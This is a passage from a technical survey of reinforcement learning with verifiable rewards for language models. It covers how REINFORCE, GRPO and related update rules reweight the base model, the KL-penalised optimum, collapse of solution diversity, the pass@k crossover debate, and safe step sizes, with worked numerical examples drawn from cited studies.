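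Now let the questions compete for one parameter. The second question asks for the average speed of a machine that runs for one hour at speed 2 and one hour at speed 8, so here averaging is the right method and gives 5. Suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart. It adds rates with probability w and averages with probability 1 − w, whichever question it gets. The right method leads to the right answer 90% of the time on the tank question and 60% of the time on the speed question, so the acceptance probabilities are 0.9w and 0.6(1−w). At w = 0.32 the tank question has its usual 0.29. Each rule then settles at a different point:

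| | w | Tank question | Speed question | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.35 | above 0.99 |
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| GRPO | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Logarithm | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.375 | above 0.99 |

More training doesn't remove these differences, because no value of w solves both questions. REINFORCE lets p fall to 0 on the speed question, because a unit of probability adds 0.9 on the tank question and only 0.6 on the speed question. The logarithm keeps p above 0 on both questions, because log p falls without limit as p approaches 0. This supports the claim that h matters, but it doesn't make the logarithm the better choice. REINFORCE has the highest pass@1, so it is better for a user who takes only one answer.

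Real models lie between these two cases. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to maximise pass@8. Over five runs, pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, which suggests that the questions were competing. But MaxRL, which also favours hard questions, raised both pass@1 and pass@64 in the comparison by Sun and colleagues. The weights may explain part of the difference. The weight for pass@8 is 8(1−p)⁷, which is almost zero for easy questions, so training does little to stop their p from falling, whereas MaxRL's weight, 1/p, is always at least 1.

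Zheng studies a family of weights p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives REINFORCE and γ = 1 maximises log p. The best γ depends on the evaluation metric, how strongly each question's p responds to the parameters, and the noise in the gradient estimate. Noise is a particular problem for large values of γ, because they put the most weight on groups with only one or two accepted responses.

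## Training as reweighting of the base model

The rules compared above differ in how much weight they give each question. Within a single question, it also matters which accepted responses gain the probability that the rejected ones lose. If training maximises reward minus a KL penalty and reaches the optimum, every accepted response gains by the same factor, so the trained model is the base model with its rejected responses scaled down. In practice, gradient training instead favours the accepted responses that were already common.

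### The optimum with a KL penalty

Fix a question and write o for a whole response, reasoning trace and final answer together. Training with a KL penalty maximises

Σ π(o) R(o) − β Σ π(o) log(π(o)/π₀(o))

over all policies whose probabilities add up to 1. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles that constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(o) to zero gives

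R(o) − β (log(π(o)/π₀(o)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, log π(o) equals log π₀(o) + R(o)/β plus a constant. The optimal policy is therefore

π*(o) = π₀(o) × exp(R(o)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a reward of 1 or 0, the odds of acceptance, p/(1−p), grow by a factor of exp(1/β). The ratio between any two accepted responses stays what it was in the base model, because both gain the same factor.

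For the tank question, the base odds are 0.29/0.71, or 0.41. At β = 0.5 the factor is e², or 7.4, which raises the odds to 3.0 and p to 0.75. In the earlier twelve-text version of the question, the probability of the text that adds the rates rises from 0.28 to 0.725 and that of the formula text from 0.01 to 0.026, so their ratio is still 28 to 1.

The same β has very different effects on easy and hard questions. In the table, p₀ is the base model's acceptance probability, and the KL divergence from the base model is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

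| β | Odds multiplied by | p from p₀ = 0.29 | Cost | p from p₀ = 0.01 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9999 | 1.24 | 0.996 | 4.56 |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* recommends choosing a target acceptance rate and calculating β from it, because it is hard to predict the resulting policy from β alone. A target of 0.9 requires β = 0.32 when p₀ is 0.29, and β = 0.15 when p₀ is 0.01.

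Published recipes use much smaller values of β. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, which with a reward of 0 or 1 would multiply the odds of acceptance by about 70 billion. At the optimum, the verifier would then almost certainly accept the model's answer, even on a question that the base model gets right once in a billion tries. Real runs stop far short of this, so the formula describes the optimum of the objective rather than the model that training produces.

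### What accuracy costs

As β goes to 0, the probability of rejected responses also goes to 0, and the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on acceptance, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calls the filtered model. Drawing responses from the base model and discarding the rejected ones gives samples from the filtered model without any training. A trained language model can come close to the filtered model but never match it exactly, because a language model gives every response some probability, including rejected ones.

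Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that the filtered model is the closest to the base model of all policies that write only accepted responses. For any such policy q, the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ filtered model) − log p₀

The divergence from the filtered model is zero only if q is the filtered model, so a model whose answers are all accepted must diverge from the base model by at least −log p₀. This minimum is 1.24 nats for the tank question and 4.6 nats for a question with p₀ = 0.01. Each halving of p₀ adds 0.69 nats.

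A partial improvement costs less. The cheapest way to reach an acceptance probability p is to scale all accepted responses by one factor and all rejected responses by another, at a cost of

p log(p/p₀) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−p₀))

This formula gave the earlier figure of 0.21 for raising accuracy on the tank question to 0.60. A policy that also changes the proportions among accepted responses diverges more from the base model for the same accuracy.

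Without a penalty, all policies whose outputs the verifier always accepts score equally. Even a tiny penalty (β > 0) gives the filtered model the highest score among them, and training will favour it provided that training finds the optimum.

### Keep the accepted samples, refit, repeat

A model can also move toward the filtered model without a penalty, by repeatedly sampling responses, keeping the accepted ones and refitting, in a cycle like that of *STaR*. In *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Xu (2026) treats this procedure as a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is the reasoning. The expectation step forms the distribution q of accepted responses under the current model, and the maximisation step raises the model's average log-probability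 for responses drawn from q.

Xu proves that a round of this procedure never lowers expected reward. For one question and a reward of 0 or 1, the proof starts from an inequality that holds for any distribution q over accepted responses:

log p ≥ Σ q(o) log(π(o)/q(o))

This is Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal when q is the current policy conditioned on acceptance, because π(o)/q(o) is then p for every accepted response. Now refit the model while holding q fixed:

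log p(new) ≥ Σ q(o) log(π_new(o)/q(o)) ≥ Σ q(o) log(π_old(o)/q(o)) = log p(old)

The middle step requires the refit to succeed, meaning that it gives responses from q at least as high an average log-probability as before. The equality at the end requires q to be the exact posterior, which is the old policy's true distribution over accepted responses. In the earlier example of samples from an outdated model, the refit succeeded, but p fell because q was not the exact posterior.

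With many questions, Xu's q pools the accepted responses to all of them, so the theorem's guarantee applies only to the average across questions. In practice neither condition holds exactly. A group of 16 responses to the tank question contains four or five accepted ones on average, which gives only a rough estimate of q. A few gradient steps on a batch also may not improve the fit to the true q.

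Xu's practical algorithm departs further from the theorem because it passes standardised rewards through a sigmoid and subtracts a baseline. It still performed about as well as GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B it scored 88.8% on GSM8K, compared with 86.7% for GRPO. With the 14-billion-parameter model it scored 80.8% on harder MATH problems, and GRPO scored 81.6%.

Shenfeld and colleagues use the same alternation to explain why reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. They prove that if each refit is exact or nearly exact, the rounds converge to the policy closest to the base model among those that the model can represent and whose outputs are all accepted. The proof also requires the representable policies to form an exponential family, which they acknowledge is not generally true of neural networks. A single gradient step is far from an exact refit.

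Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments support a weaker version of the claim. On science questions, GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that used only accepted responses both matched the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model, even without a KL penalty. In a small image-classification task, they could calculate the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base model. Supervised training on labels drawn from this distribution preserved more of the model's earlier skill than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that reinforcement learning gets near the distribution without reaching it.

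### Mroueh's recursion for GRPO

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the gap between the advantages of an accepted and a rejected response depends on the current p. Mroueh works out what this does to the optimum. In each round, the policy maximises the average advantage, computed with the previous round's p, minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The gap between the two advantages is 1/√(p(1−p) + ε), where ε is a small smoothing constant. This gap takes the place of the reward difference of 1 in the exponential formula, which gives a recursion for the success probability:

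pₙ = 1 / (1 + ((1−p₀)/p₀) × exp(−1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1−pₙ₋₁) + ε))))

For the tank question at β = 0.5, one round raises p from 0.29 to about 0.97, whereas the plain reward raises it to 0.75. The gap between the advantages is 2.2 instead of 1, which has the same effect as dividing β by 2.2.

Mroueh proves that any fixed point, a value that the recursion maps to itself, lies above p₀. The exponential is less than 1, so the denominator is less than 1 + (1−p₀)/p₀ = 1/p₀, and the result must exceed p₀. The same inequality applies to every round, so p is above p₀ after each one.

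The theorem has four conditions:

- The starting probability p₀ is strictly between 0 and 1. (If it is 0, it stays 0.)
- The smoothing constant ε is positive. Without it the recursion is not continuous at 0 and 1, and a fixed point may not exist.
- The model can represent any policy, and each round finds the exact optimum.
- There is no clipping.

Under the recursion, the probability of a correct answer need not rise at every round. At β = 2, the probability for the tank question goes from 0.29 to 0.55, then drops to 0.53 and settles there. The recursion can also have several fixed points. With ε = 0.00001, the value in Mroueh's plots, there is another fixed point very close to 1 at β = 2, but a run that starts at 0.29 doesn't reach it. Mroueh proves convergence only for runs that start close enough to a suitable fixed point, and shows a case, with β = 5 and p₀ = 0.001, that never settles.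 Rad and colleagues study a continuous-time version with a KL penalty and find resting points strictly between 0 and 1 for any positive β.

Mroueh tested the theory by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K at β = 0.1. The average success rate on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, and questions with a starting rate of 0 hardly moved, as the recursion predicts. But at β = 0.1 the recursion also predicts that p will exceed 0.99 after one round for any question that starts above one in a million. It therefore greatly overestimated the improvement, presumably because a real round of training takes a few gradient steps and doesn't reach the optimum. Mroueh also proves that the real success probability stays near the fixed point if such errors add up to a small total, but in this experiment they did not.

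Like the gradient argument, the proof applies to any response the verifier accepts, including wrong ones, which keep their share of the total probability of accepted responses.

### How gradient training departs from reweighting

Reweighting raises the logits of all accepted responses by the same amount. Gradient ascent doesn't. If every response has its own logit, the derivative of p with respect to the logit of an accepted response is π(o)(1−p), which is larger for a more probable response. For two accepted responses with probabilities π₁ and π₂, subtracting one rate from the other gives

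d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − p)

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) give this equation as the departure from what they call the filter. When two responses earn the same reward, the more common one still becomes more likely relative to the other, because the model samples it more often and training therefore raises its logit more often.

The twelve-text version of the tank question shows how large the effect can be. The table compares reweighting with exact gradient flow at the same values of p.

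| p | Ratio of common to formula text, reweighting | Ratio, gradient flow | Probability of formula text, reweighting | Probability, gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 28 | 28 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 28 | 63 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| 0.90 | 28 | 462 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 28 | about 4,100 | 0.034 | 0.0002 |

Under gradient flow, the formula text becomes less likely from the start, even though the verifier always accepts it. With only one question, REINFORCE, GRPO and the logarithm all follow this path at different speeds.

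*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives a more general equation that allows unequal rewards, and concludes that training on expected reward inevitably concentrates probability on one outcome. A small lead produces larger updates, which increase the lead. For equal rewards, however, the factor 1−p shrinks as training succeeds, so the drift slows. If the two correct texts start at 0.15 and 0.14, their ratio is only 2.3 when p reaches 0.90 and 15 when it reaches 0.99. The leading text gets all the probability only in the limit, and two texts with exactly equal probabilities stay equal.

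Sampling noise removes even that protection. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) ran GRPO on a small set of outputs, three of them correct. Even when all outputs started with equal probability, training collapsed onto one correct output, and chance decided which. They also describe a point of no return, where a response's probability is so far below 1/G (G is the group size) that it rarely appears in a group. It is then rarely pushed up, and it loses probability as others gain. In the table above, the chance that a group of 16 contains the formula text falls from 15% at the start to 3% when p reaches 0.90.

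In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) measured how often such losses are permanent. They simulated a policy over 300 responses, including two groups of correct ones, with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.01 or 0.05. In 832 of 900 runs, one group's expected number of samples per batch fell below one within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered in the next 200 updates. The optimum of the penalised objective keeps both groups in their original proportions, so the loss came entirely from the optimisation process.

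### When the KL penalty does not preserve variety

Variety can also disappear at the optimum if the model cannot represent the filtered model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where the verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. It can still be right nearly every time by repeating one token. At β = 0.1, it wrote 0, 0, 0 with probability 0.97, which left little probability for the other eight valid sequences. Another policy of the same kind is much closer to the filtered model by one measure of divergence, but only 39% of its sequences are valid. In this example, the limited model has to give up either accuracy or variety.

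Something similar can happen to solution methods. Suppose that adding the rates works 90% of the time and using the formula works 80% of the time. If the model could scale down each failed attempt separately, the odds of adding the rates rather than using the formula would rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.8. If it can choose a method but cannot tell which attempts will fail, each method acts like a single response whose reward is its success rate. The optimum then multiplies those odds by exp(0.1/β), which is about 12 at β = 0.04 and more than 10⁴³ at β = 0.001.

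Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by enough relative to β, the optimum of the penalised objective puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. They define a strategy as a group of responses whose probabilities tend to rise and fall together during training. In their tests, these groups matched recognisable solution methods.

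They also argue that the loss of strategies eventually destroys accuracy. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose and then dropped abruptly under all five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. They prove that training concentrates on one strategy and that good accuracy requires several, but both proofs rely on idealised conditions. GRPO runs can also collapse because of a mismatch between the sampling and training programs. Still, their remedy, which prompts the model with several methods per question and balances progress among them, did prevent the drop.

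### Measured loss of variety

Ordinary learning also makes outputs less varied by removing wrong ones, so this loss of variety has to be measured separately. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore looks only at valid accepted responses and measures their effective number of solutions, which is the exponential of their entropy. For the two correct texts in the tank example, this number starts at 1.16. Reweighting leaves it unchanged, while gradient flow reduces it to 1.02 by the time p reaches 0.90.

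d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of problems with many right answers, such as colouring a graph. Its verifier reports which solution a response found as well as whether it is correct. Their measure of variety is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three update rules in five domains, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 cases. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

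The strongest commercial models also show little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Without a measurement from before reinforcement learning, this result can't show how much of the concentration RLVR caused. The Qwen experiments are better evidence of that.

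Several remedies make how strongly training reinforces a solution depend less on how common that solution is. Sinha and colleagues divide the reward by the estimated probability of the outcome. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct responses, which raised pass@64 on the 2024 AIME by up to 10 percentage points. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each solution found and train on all of them equally often, which improved both accuracy and variety at three model sizes. These results suggest that higher accuracy doesn't require concentration.

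Lochab and colleagues also say that concentration causes the fall in pass@k that often accompanies a rise in pass@1. The connection can't be direct, because pass@k on a single question depends on p and not on how many different solutions make up p. A model that always writes the same correct solution to the tank question has a pass@k of 1 on that question. Concentration can reduce pass@k only on other questions, where the favoured method fails and a discarded one would have worked.

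## Sampling correct answers and taking small enough steps

Two of the earlier premises can fail in practice. Training may sample no correct responses, and a step may be too large or may not follow the expected gradient closely enough. Suppose for now that the verifier makes no errors, so p = c and "accepted" means "correct".

### When no correct answer appears

As in the one-logit model, training on a question with p = 0 leaves p at 0. A probability can't be negative, so p is at its minimum, where the exact gradient of a smooth function is zero. Only updates for other questions can change p.

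A language model gives every token some probability, so p, the probability of a correct response, is almost never exactly 0. But it can be too small for a correct response to turn up in the samples. At p = 0.01, the chance that a group of eight responses contains a correct one is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, so the question contributes to an update about once in 13 visits. At p = 0.0001, it contributes about once in 1,250. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during training. If all of them had been for one question with a p of one in a billion, the chance of getting even one correct response would have been about 0.5%.

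The same problem affects rare solutions to questions that the model often gets right. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update but contains no example of a particular kind of correct response. If that kind has probability τ and the group has G responses, the chance is

(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that the rare kind is absent. The other two remove groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, since these produce no update. In the twelve-text version of the tank question, p is 0.29 and the formula text has τ = 0.01. The chance that a group produces an update but lacks the formula text is 40% for groups of 2, 86% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 28% for groups of 128. The risk is greatest at the group sizes that developers commonly use, because very small groups often produce no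 update and very large ones usually include the rare text.

On the 2025 AIME, GRPO with groups of 8 responses had a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@256 than GRPO with groups of 2. Plyusov and colleagues therefore shrink the advantages in groups where most responses are correct. With groups of 8, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%.

### Does training only sharpen the base model?

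Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models had higher pass@k when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has, and that the base model limits what it can learn. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, could add new reasoning patterns.

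Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give a theoretical argument for this limit. They prove that if the base model gives a correct response probability 0, training on the model's own samples can't make that probability positive. They acknowledge that real models have no exact zeros, so they also prove a bound for very rare responses. The bound contains the factor exp(1/β), which is so large at β = 0.04 that the bound allows any probability up to 1. A response too rare to sample at the start can also become common enough to sample later, after training on easier questions has changed the shared parameters.

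Their measurements are stronger evidence. They compared ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with unusually long RLVR training, with its base model. With 8,192 attempts at each of 1,547 mathematics problems, ProRL solved 3 problems that the base model never solved, and failed on 59 that the base model had solved at least once. On other subjects, with 2,048 attempts, it gained 23 and lost 76. However, on some puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym, ProRL solved nearly everything while the base model did poorly even with many attempts.

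With k this large, a problem can count as solved because of a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would hit the right one within 8,192 attempts with probability above 99.9%. The base model missed 4 of the 30 problems from 2024, so it wasn't guessing uniformly, but some of its rare successes may have been luck. Wen and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection and count only answers with valid reasoning. ProRL argues that earlier studies concentrated on mathematics, where the base models may already have had too much training, and that long training on varied tasks does extend what a model can solve.

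Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. On the Olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, its reasoning had a perplexity of 1.32 under ProRL itself and 1.52 under the base model. Wu and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that the base model could already produce these solutions, though rarely. But over 1,000 tokens, that gap makes a text about 10⁶¹ times less probable under the base model than under ProRL, so low perplexity doesn't show that the base model would ever write such a solution in practice.

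Comparisons of individual tokens have the same limitation. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it using the DAPO and SimpleRL recipes. On responses to the 2024 AIME, the next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and 98% for SimpleRL. Where they changed substantially, the trained model's most probable token was usually already among the base model's top three.

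A small share of the tokens accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The team let the base model write the responses but used the trained model's token wherever the two models differed strongly. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per response raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. With DAPO, changing about 280 raised it from 8% to over 44%. Replacing a similarly small share of the trained models' tokens with the base model's choices removed the gains. Each change was a plausible choice for the base model, but it may still have been very unlikely to make dozens of them correctly in one response.

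### When the base model really does overtake

The curves in this dispute also have statistical errors, which are easy to underestimate because estimates of pass@k at different k reuse the same responses. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) therefore tests the whole curve at once, and counts a crossover only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one. Yang retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. All four showed visible crossovers, but only one of the nine models met the criterion, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for multiple tests.

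The token limit could create or hide a crossover, because a response that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B, another mathematics model, ran out on 12% of its responses and its base model on 31%, and comparing the two showed no crossover. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, those shares fell to 0.4% and 5.6%, and the same comparison showed a statistically supported crossover.

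Yang then gave four models 128 attempts at each of 1,060 new competition problems, with the higher limit. The differences from the base models are in percentage points.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@128 | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, first loss between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, first loss between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
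| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The two smaller models had real losses, but these were much smaller than the gains in pass@1 and came from a few problems. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed every attempt at 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once. Some of these failures must be due to chance, since a model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 has a 37% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Others were persistent, as in an earlier test of ProRL, where 13 of 22 such problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

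On these problems, the trained models usually finished normally and kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time. Training can also affect equally difficult questions differently. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128, while ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on both problems, so it can't explain the difference.

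Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO in four settings and tested it on 3,000 new problems. All four models fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did at k = 4,096. Only the run with groups of eight met the full criterion for a crossover. A model fine-tuned on 1,405 written solutions, which the GRPO models never saw, gained less in pass@1 but stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems than it did at k = 4,096.

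RLVR can therefore make a model lose solutions that the base model would occasionally find, even while p rises on most questions. But the two 7-billion-parameter models showed no significant loss, and the model trained with ProRL learned to solve some puzzles that its base model could hardly solve, so the results don't establish that RLVR is generally limited to what the base model can already solve.

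### When the reward favours the right steps

A model can sample correct answers and still not learn a method that works every time. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) study a simplified model that already knows a set of operations and has to learn which one to use at each step. The verifier checks only the final answer.

For a given step, let a be the chance of success if the model chooses a particular operation and b the chance if it chooses anything else. Barzilai and colleagues call a/b the task-advantage ratio. Training on accepted responses makes the operation more likely when it is more common among accepted responses than among all responses. If the model chooses it with probability w, that difference is

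wa/p − w = (wa/p)(1 − w)(1 − b/a)

The sign depends only on whether a is larger than b. Suppose the model converts the two pipe times into rates in half of its responses to the tank question, and succeeds 40% of the time when it does (a) and 18% when it doesn't (b). Then p is still 0.29, the ratio is 2.2, and 69% of the accepted responses contain the conversion, so training makes the conversion more likely. Training would also make an irrelevant or mistaken step more likely if it happened to correlate with success.

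Their convergence theorem requires the correct operation at every step to have a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed α > 0, and every other operation to have a ratio below 1. This must hold not only for the base model but for every policy that chooses the correct operations at least as often. With a suitable learning rate and batch size, training then reaches a success rate of 1 − ε with high probability. The number of updates grows with the square of the number of steps S, in proportion to

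(1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S/m)/m²

where m is the smaller of ε and the base model's lowest probability of choosing a correct operation. The count leaves out the cost of finding accepted responses, because the procedure keeps sampling until it has them. If correct responses are very rare, that cost could be much larger than the number of updates suggests.

The size of α depends on whether partly correct reasoning helps. If each wrong step halves a response's chance of being correct, α is at least 1 however long the reasoning is. In parity problems, by contrast, the model has to multiply an unknown subset of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and any wrong subset still gives the right product half the time. Correctly choosing whether to include one number helps only if all the other choices are correct too. If the base model chooses at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), so the guaranteed training time grows exponentially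 with d.

Barzilai and colleagues also construct a case in which the success rate rises but training still ends at a poor solution. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The verifier accepts 1,1 after either prompt, and 2,2 only after the prompt 1. The model can't adapt its choices to the prompt. Initially, it writes 1 with the same probability w at each position, so its success rate is w² + (1 − w)²/2.

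Writing 1 at the first position leads to success with probability w, because the second digit must also be 1. Writing 2 leads to success with probability (1 − w)/2, because the second digit must be 2 and the prompt must be 1. The ratio for writing 1 is above 1 only if w is above 1/3. A model that starts at w = 0.2 has a success rate of 0.36. Training makes it write 2 more often, and its success rate rises to 0.5 and stays there. A model that starts at w = 0.4 has a slightly lower success rate, 0.34, but training raises it to 1. The initial success rate alone therefore doesn't show which model will learn the better solution.

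The trap also depends on the update rule. It appears when training pools the accepted responses to both prompts, which gives the same update direction as REINFORCE. If training instead maximised the average of log p over the two prompts, w would rise to 1 from any positive starting value, because the logarithm heavily penalises a falling success rate on the prompt 2. A model that could choose differently for each prompt would also avoid the trap, because only 1,1 earns a reward after the prompt 2.

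In *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*, Rubin and Ringel (2026) find that such traps are not inevitable. They study models that compute a long product one element at a time and store a separate set of probabilities for each situation at each step. They prove that for simple models of this kind with independent inputs, expected reward has no local maximum below the global maximum. Local maxima appear when the steps share parameters and the inputs are correlated. Even without them, training can stall on flat regions or because gradient estimates are noisy. A small transformer often failed at the task, but often learned it perfectly when training strongly favored keeping its choices random and the problems became progressively harder.

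### How large a step can be

In the one-logit model, a step of any size that raises the logit also raises p. With more possible responses, too large a step can lower p. Suppose that raising a parameter from 0 to θ multiplies the weight of the correct responses to the tank question by exp(θ) and the weight of one rare wrong answer by exp(10θ), while the weights of the other wrong answers stay the same. Each probability is the corresponding weight divided by the total weight. At θ = 0, the correct responses have probability 0.29, the rare wrong answer 0.01 and the others 0.70.

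The gradient of p at this point is positive, so a small enough increase in θ raises p. A step of 0.1 raises p from 0.29 to 0.31, but a step of 0.5 lowers it to 0.18 and a step of 1 lowers it to 0.004, because the rare wrong answer has become the most likely response. When p is 0.004, only about 6% of groups of 16 contain a correct response, so training has few correct samples it can use to raise p again.

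Suk and Duan analyse how large a step can safely be. They call g⁺ − g⁻, the contrast between accepted and rejected responses in the earlier gradient formula, the Gradient Gap. If an update moves the parameters a distance η in direction w, its alignment Δ is the inner product of w with the Gradient Gap. To a first approximation, the log-odds of success, log(p/(1−p)), change by ηΔ. Suk and Duan bound the error:

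|change in log-odds − ηΔ| ≤ Cη²

The constant C depends on how large ∇log π can be and how quickly it changes with the parameters. The expected gain grows in proportion to the step size η, but the possible error grows with η², so p must rise if Δ is positive and η is below Δ/C. This condition applies to the actual update direction, including one estimated from a few samples. If a noisy estimate makes Δ negative, a sufficiently small step in that direction lowers p.

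Their convergence theorem allows steps up to half that size, Δ/(2C), and puts a separate upper limit on η. Each step then adds at least ηΔ/2 to the log-odds of success, so the odds grow by a factor of at least exp(M/2), where M is the sum of ηΔ over all steps. Raising p on the tank question from 0.29 to 0.90 multiplies the odds by 22, so M = 6.2 is enough. p approaches 1 if M grows without limit, but stays below 1 if M is bounded and the steps shrink fast enough.

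Suk and Duan also construct a problem in which every update has positive alignment, but steps larger than a threshold lower p at every update and drive it to 0. The threshold is proportional to Δ, as in the convergence theorem, although the constants differ. This example shows that large steps can cause collapse, but not that they always do.

For responses generated one token at a time, the safe step also depends on the typical response length T and on p. In simplified form, it must be no larger than a constant times

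Δ × (1 − p)/T

Longer responses need smaller steps because a parameter change affects every token. Steps must also shrink as the probability of a correct answer approaches 1, because a change that is small overall can be large relative to the small share of responses that are still wrong.

GRPO in its original form averages over the tokens of each response, which gives the right dependence on length. It also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its effective step is proportional to √(p(1−p))/T. The ratio of this step to the safe step is proportional to √(p/(1−p)), which is 0.64 at p = 0.29, 3 at p = 0.90 and about 10 at p = 0.99. With a fixed learning rate, a step that is safe at the start can become too large near the end. Suk and Duan suggest that this may explain why training often stops improving before accuracy reaches 100%. REINFORCE, which doesn't divide by the standard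 deviation, takes smaller steps near p = 1 but doesn't adjust them for length.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO on three mathematics datasets, its accuracy rose with the accumulated alignment roughly as the theory predicts, though the alignment was estimated using a formula from the same theory. With many questions, the guarantee again covers only average success, and a step that suits one question may be too large for another.

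### Older samples and clipping

When training takes several steps on one batch, the later steps use samples from a slightly older policy, which can lower p, as the twelve-text example showed. Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give an exact formula for the change in p. Let uᵢ be the probability of token i under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For responses of n tokens sampled from the old policy,

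p(new) − p(old) = E[R × (u₁u₂…uₙ − 1)]

Multiplying a response's old probability by the product u₁u₂…uₙ gives its new probability. Because this product can vary enormously between samples, PPO and GRPO use an approximation that amounts to replacing u₁u₂…uₙ − 1 with the sum of the changes uᵢ − 1. For the earlier thousand-token response that became 2.7 times as probable, u₁u₂…uₙ − 1 is 1.7, but the sum is 1.0.

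Yoon and colleagues bound the damage from this approximation. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions after any partial response, where total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Then

p(new) − p(old) ≥ approximate gain − 2n(n−1)D²

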